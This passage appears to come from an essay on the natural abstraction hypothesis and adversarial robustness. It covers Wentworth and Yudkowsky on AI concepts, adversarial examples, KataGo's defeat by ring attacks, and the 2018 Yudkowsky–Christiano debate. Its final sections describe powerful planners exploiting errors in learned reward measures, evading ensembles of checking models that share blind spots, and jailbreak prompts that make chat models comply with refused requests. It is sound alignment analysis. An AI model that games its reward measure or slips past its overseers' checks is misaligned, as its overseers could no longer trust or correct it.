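To be aligned, a system must act on human values as well as represent them. Its training data can only be a proxy for those values, such as ratings from people. In Wentworth's hopeful scenario, the ratings are good enough to lead the system to its existing concept of human values, but too noisy for it to learn to predict the raters instead. Wentworth gave this a 10% to 20% chance if the system had the concept. Multiplying by the 70% chance that it does gives 7% to 14%, consistent with the essay's overall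 estimate of about 10%.

In *My AI Model Delta Compared To Yudkowsky* (2024), Wentworth considers what would happen if the hypothesis were false. If human concepts have no faithful translation into an AI's concepts, even a system that tries to follow instructions will do something else. A powerful system that wanted to keep humans around might replace them with whatever fitted its own idea of "human" and used fewer resources. Wentworth thinks a 99% chance of catastrophe would then be reasonable. He gives a 10% to 20% chance that Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, is basically right to reject the hypothesis.

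Yudkowsky's reply was less sweeping than that rejection suggests. He would not be surprised to find a concept of electrons in an AI, but he expects larger differences in concepts about actions, and the largest in concepts that depend on how the mind holding them works. For example, a system that has nothing like effort may have no concept of "easy to understand". He puts human values and corrigibility (the disposition to accept correction) in this last group. Most experiments with image classifiers use subjects like cats and trucks, so they are an easy test of the hypothesis.

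Yudkowsky also guessed that more of his disagreement with Wentworth was about whether machine learning can reliably direct an AI towards a chosen goal, even when the AI has the right concept. Wentworth doubted that they disagreed much about this, and does not expect ordinary training to do so reliably either.

### What non-robust features imply for the hypothesis

Non-robust features are useful summaries that some networks share and people lack. Unless they are artefacts of how people collected the photographs, they contradict the strictest form of the hypothesis, in which all capable minds find the same set of abstractions. In a looser form, the world offers a limited stock of useful abstractions and different minds may draw different ones from it, so networks could share a set that people don't use. However, Wang and colleagues found almost no overall similarity between the pixel sensitivities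 of standard networks with different designs, so any such set probably accounts for only a small part of what those networks respond to.

Some non-robust features survive random noise, so defenders can't rule them all out as natural abstractions by arguing that noise destroys fragile patterns. In Tsipras and colleagues' task with 400 weak signals, doubling the variance of the noise in each signal lowers the accuracy of their average only from 99.997% to 99.8%, but a small, deliberately chosen change to the signals reverses the average.

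A better defence distinguishes a concept from the evidence for it. Someone who recognises a cat by its sound has the same concept of a cat as someone who recognises it by sight. Likewise, a network might use patterns that people can't see as evidence for the same category that people have in mind. An adversarial example would then be forged evidence, and the network's concept could still be the human one. This defence preserves the hypothesis but offers little reassurance about alignment, because searching for inputs that the network labels "cat" can still produce forged evidence.

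Another possibility is that training stopped at a stage when networks lack the capacity or data for human concepts and rely on confused ones. Photograph classifiers may be especially prone to this because they learn from still, flat images, while people see a moving, three-dimensional world. Shape bias is the tendency to go by an object's shape instead of its surface texture. One reply to Davis's essay pointed to ViT-22B, a very large image network with a shape bias of 87%, compared with 96% for people.

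But relying on shape is different from resisting attacks, as others in the discussion agreed. They also questioned whether scale alone had caused the improvement. If invisible patterns help a network predict labels, making the network larger doesn't remove the incentive to use them. Getting a network to stop relying on them probably requires different data or a different training goal.

Metamers show a limit of the hypothesis, which concerns summaries of a shared environment. A photograph's noise-like metamer hardly ever occurs in that environment, so two systems could agree about every natural image of a dog and still disagree about such metamers. The same limit applies to the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, because the agreement behind it is also on natural data. This limit matters because a powerful search can take a system well outside the range of natural data.

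### Abstractions and the observer

Critics argue that shared abstractions reveal more about the minds that share them than about the world. *Abstractions are not Natural* describes a game on a 6-by-6 grid of black and white pixels, in which a player moves a cursor and can flip the pixel under it. One player wants the top half black and the bottom half white. Another wants the inner 4-by-4 square black and the outer rim white.

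Both players see the same grid and must use short programs, so neither can write a separate rule for each pixel. The first player will probably form concepts of the top and bottom halves, while the second will probably form concepts of the square and the rim. The author says other differences also matter, such as those in senses and memory. For example, a system with a black-and-white camera cannot directly learn "blue". If two systems must match in all these respects before they share abstractions, the hypothesis becomes almost trivial.

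A defender of the hypothesis replied that systems need similar environments to converge, but not similar goals or senses. People can't see infrared light, yet they discovered it and now use the concept. The hypothesis applies most strongly to systems whose goals require general abilities, because they have to learn most of the useful abstractions in their environment. If such capable systems still failed to converge because their goals or constraints differed, that would count against the hypothesis.

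The two pixel players are too narrow by this standard to test the hypothesis well, and so is an image classifier that only chooses among 1,000 labels. The evidence from adversarial examples therefore weighs less against the hypothesis than it first appears. But the standard also makes the hypothesis harder to test, since a defender can always say that a system that failed to converge wasn't general enough. A fair test would have to specify in advance how general a system must be.

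The defender also expects natural abstractions to form a discrete set, so that capable systems settle on one concept of a tree rather than on any of a continuous range of slightly different concepts.

### A Go program that miscounts

The Go program KataGo is evidence against this last claim. It learned mainly by playing against itself and became far stronger than human players, but an attacking program found a way to beat it, and people learned to use the same strategy. A reply to Davis's essay raised KataGo because self-play might seem to remove the problem by constantly giving the program an opponent that looks for its weaknesses.

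People can understand this strategy, unlike the speckle in an altered photograph. In Go, a connected group of stones is captured when it has no liberties, which are empty points next to the group. The attacker gets KataGo to build a large ring-shaped group, then surrounds it. KataGo treats the group as safe until it is too late to save it.

One guess about the cause, offered without direct evidence, is that KataGo learned a way of counting liberties that fails on rings. Suppose it keeps a count at each stone, adding that stone's liberties to the counts passed along from farther down the group. The count stops at the ends of an open chain, but it can go round a ring more than once. If the ring has two liberties left and the count goes round twice, the total is four. To avoid this, KataGo would need extra memory to keep track of which stones it has already counted.

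Both ways of counting agree on nearly every position in normal play, because large rings are rare. If the guess is right, KataGo learned a concept very close to liberties but not the same, even though Go's rules are simple and exact. Supporters of the natural abstraction hypothesis can reply that KataGo almost learned the right concept and needed more robust training. However, Tseng and colleagues reported in 2024 that defences, including adversarial training, could stop the known attack but not newly trained attackers.

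In this case, the rules of Go make clear who won, and no invisible pixel patterns are involved. A learned measure can therefore have exploitable errors even when people easily understand both the measure and the mistake.

### Yudkowsky and Christiano in 2018

*Ironing Out the Squiggles* takes its title from a 2018 exchange about Paul Christiano's research agenda for aligning AI systems that learn by methods such as gradient descent. Yudkowsky named the difficulty of robust machine learning as one of two critical disagreements.

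Yudkowsky accepted that gradient descent could produce human-level thinking, but expected it to leave "weird squiggles" in the learned function, so that some inputs would look typical of the training data but be labelled differently from how people intended. He doubted that anyone would develop a competitive form of supervised learning without such flaws before people tried to build human-level AI, and wrote that no realistic increase in computing power would be enough to remove them. He still supported work on the problem, and would have recommended giving Ian Goodfellow $1 billion for it if Goodfellow could use the money well.

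Christiano thought that classifying every perturbation of natural images correctly, rather than most of them, simply takes a larger network and therefore more data. He expected adversarial training to work with enough of both, and asked whether Yudkowsky would predict the opposite.

Results since then support parts of both positions. Larger robust models resist attacks better, as Christiano expected. But the best still fall well short of people, and according to the forecast from 238 training runs, human robustness was far out of practical reach for 2024 methods. These results can't refute a prediction about "enough" capacity and data, because it doesn't specify how much is enough.

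Robust models are also usually less accurate on ordinary images, which matters because Yudkowsky's prediction was about competitive methods. A developer might have to choose between a model that performs better in normal use and one that fails less badly under attack. The evidence so far favours Yudkowsky's doubt that more computing power is a practical remedy, but it doesn't rule out that a better training method could succeed.

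### Davis's reading and the replies

Davis was more hopeful in 2024, though without claiming expertise. Davis argued that a classifier is robust in the sense that matters if any change to an image that alters the classifier's answer would also alter a person's answer. No program can check this by itself, because people have to say what the changed image shows.

Davis describes attacks on the robust MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues as an early sign of progress. When the Euclidean budget reached about 4, the attack began changing the shapes of digits instead of adding what looked like noise. For example, it removed part of the loop of a 9 to make a 7 or a 4. Gaziv and colleagues later used robust models to find changes that also altered what people saw. Davis took this result as a clue that researchers may be able to "iron out the squiggles".

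Reznik and colleagues' November 2026 experiment weakens that clue, because the category boundaries of highly robust classifiers still differed from people's. A search for extreme cases depends on those boundaries, so the newer result is more directly relevant to the alignment worry.

One reply to Davis was that adversarial training may only make a network rely less on particular features, without fixing the underlying problem. It also requires correct labels for the attacked inputs and a designer who can specify which attacks are possible. These may not be available for values and plans.

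Researchers who study adversarial images set a perturbation budget, which limits how much an attacker can change an image, and they assume that no change within it alters the correct label. In alignment, the attacker is a powerful AI system searching for ways to change the world, and nobody knows how to list what it might do. A designer also cannot assume that similar plans are equally good. For example, adding the word "not" to an instruction changes very little of the text but can reverse its effect.

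Asking people to judge every new case would be slow and expensive. It might also be unreliable, because human judgement could have its own blind spots, as Gaziv and colleagues' images suggest. A network trained to match human verdicts on extreme cases would then learn people's errors too.

In another exchange, one commenter doubted that most categories people care about, such as profitable business plans, have boundaries smooth enough to allow a robust classifier. The reply was that a function from plans to profits exists whether or not its boundary is smooth, and that the danger is learning a version that is accurate on normal plans but wrong on artificial ones. The commenter then argued that a tiny change to a plan can have huge consequences, and compared a plan's success to a fractal, a pattern that stays irregular however closely one looks. If so, a network that classifies all similar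 plans the same way will sometimes be wrong about them.

### From pictures to plans

The argument about search applies to plans as well as pictures, because it requires only a learned measure with errors and a search strong enough to find them. KataGo's defeats and the reward-model experiment both meet these conditions.

Searching for good plans is more like generating metamers than like running an ordinary adversarial attack. An ordinary attack must stay close to a photograph that people already understand, while a planner usually has no such limit. Invariances therefore matter at least as much as sensitivities. If a measure of good outcomes ignores something people care about, the planner can sacrifice it. But a plan has to work in the real world, which rules out many of the strange inputs that a search over pixels can reach.

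Combining different networks is less useful when they share the same errors. Suppose a system uses two measures like the one in the first table and takes the lower score. If their errors are unrelated, both will overrate about one plan in 100 million. If half of each measure's errors are shared, both will overrate about one in 20,000, and a search through 100,000 plans will almost certainly find one.

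A second measure would catch errors like Nakkiran's perturbations, which fooled one network but almost never another. It would miss errors that come from non-robust features both measures rely on. A search can also target several measures at once, as Elsayed and colleagues did with ten image networks, and a search that uses gradients can find errors far too rare to turn up in random samples. Combining measures therefore helps most when designers train them differently and limit the search.

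It is much less clear whether abstract concepts in language models, such as honesty or harm, have blind spots like those of image classifiers. Adversarial prompts can get chat models to comply with requests they were trained to refuse. This shows that the models' behaviour can fail on worst-case inputs, but a model might recognise a request as harmful and comply anyway. In that case, its concept of harm would be sound, and the fault would lie in how the model uses it.

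Researchers could separate these possibilities with a version of the metamer test. They would take the activations a language model uses to represent "honest", search for texts that strongly produce them, and ask people whether those texts are honest. The search should cover readable, realistic texts as well as strings of random characters, because it is more dangerous for a model to overrate the honesty of a persuasive lie than that of gibberish.

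They could then test whether the same texts fool other models, and whether a model corrects itself when it has time to reason. If the failures differed between models, checking one model's judgments against another's would offer some protection. If many models rated the same lies as honest, adding more of them as judges would help little, and developers would need another way to check the answers.
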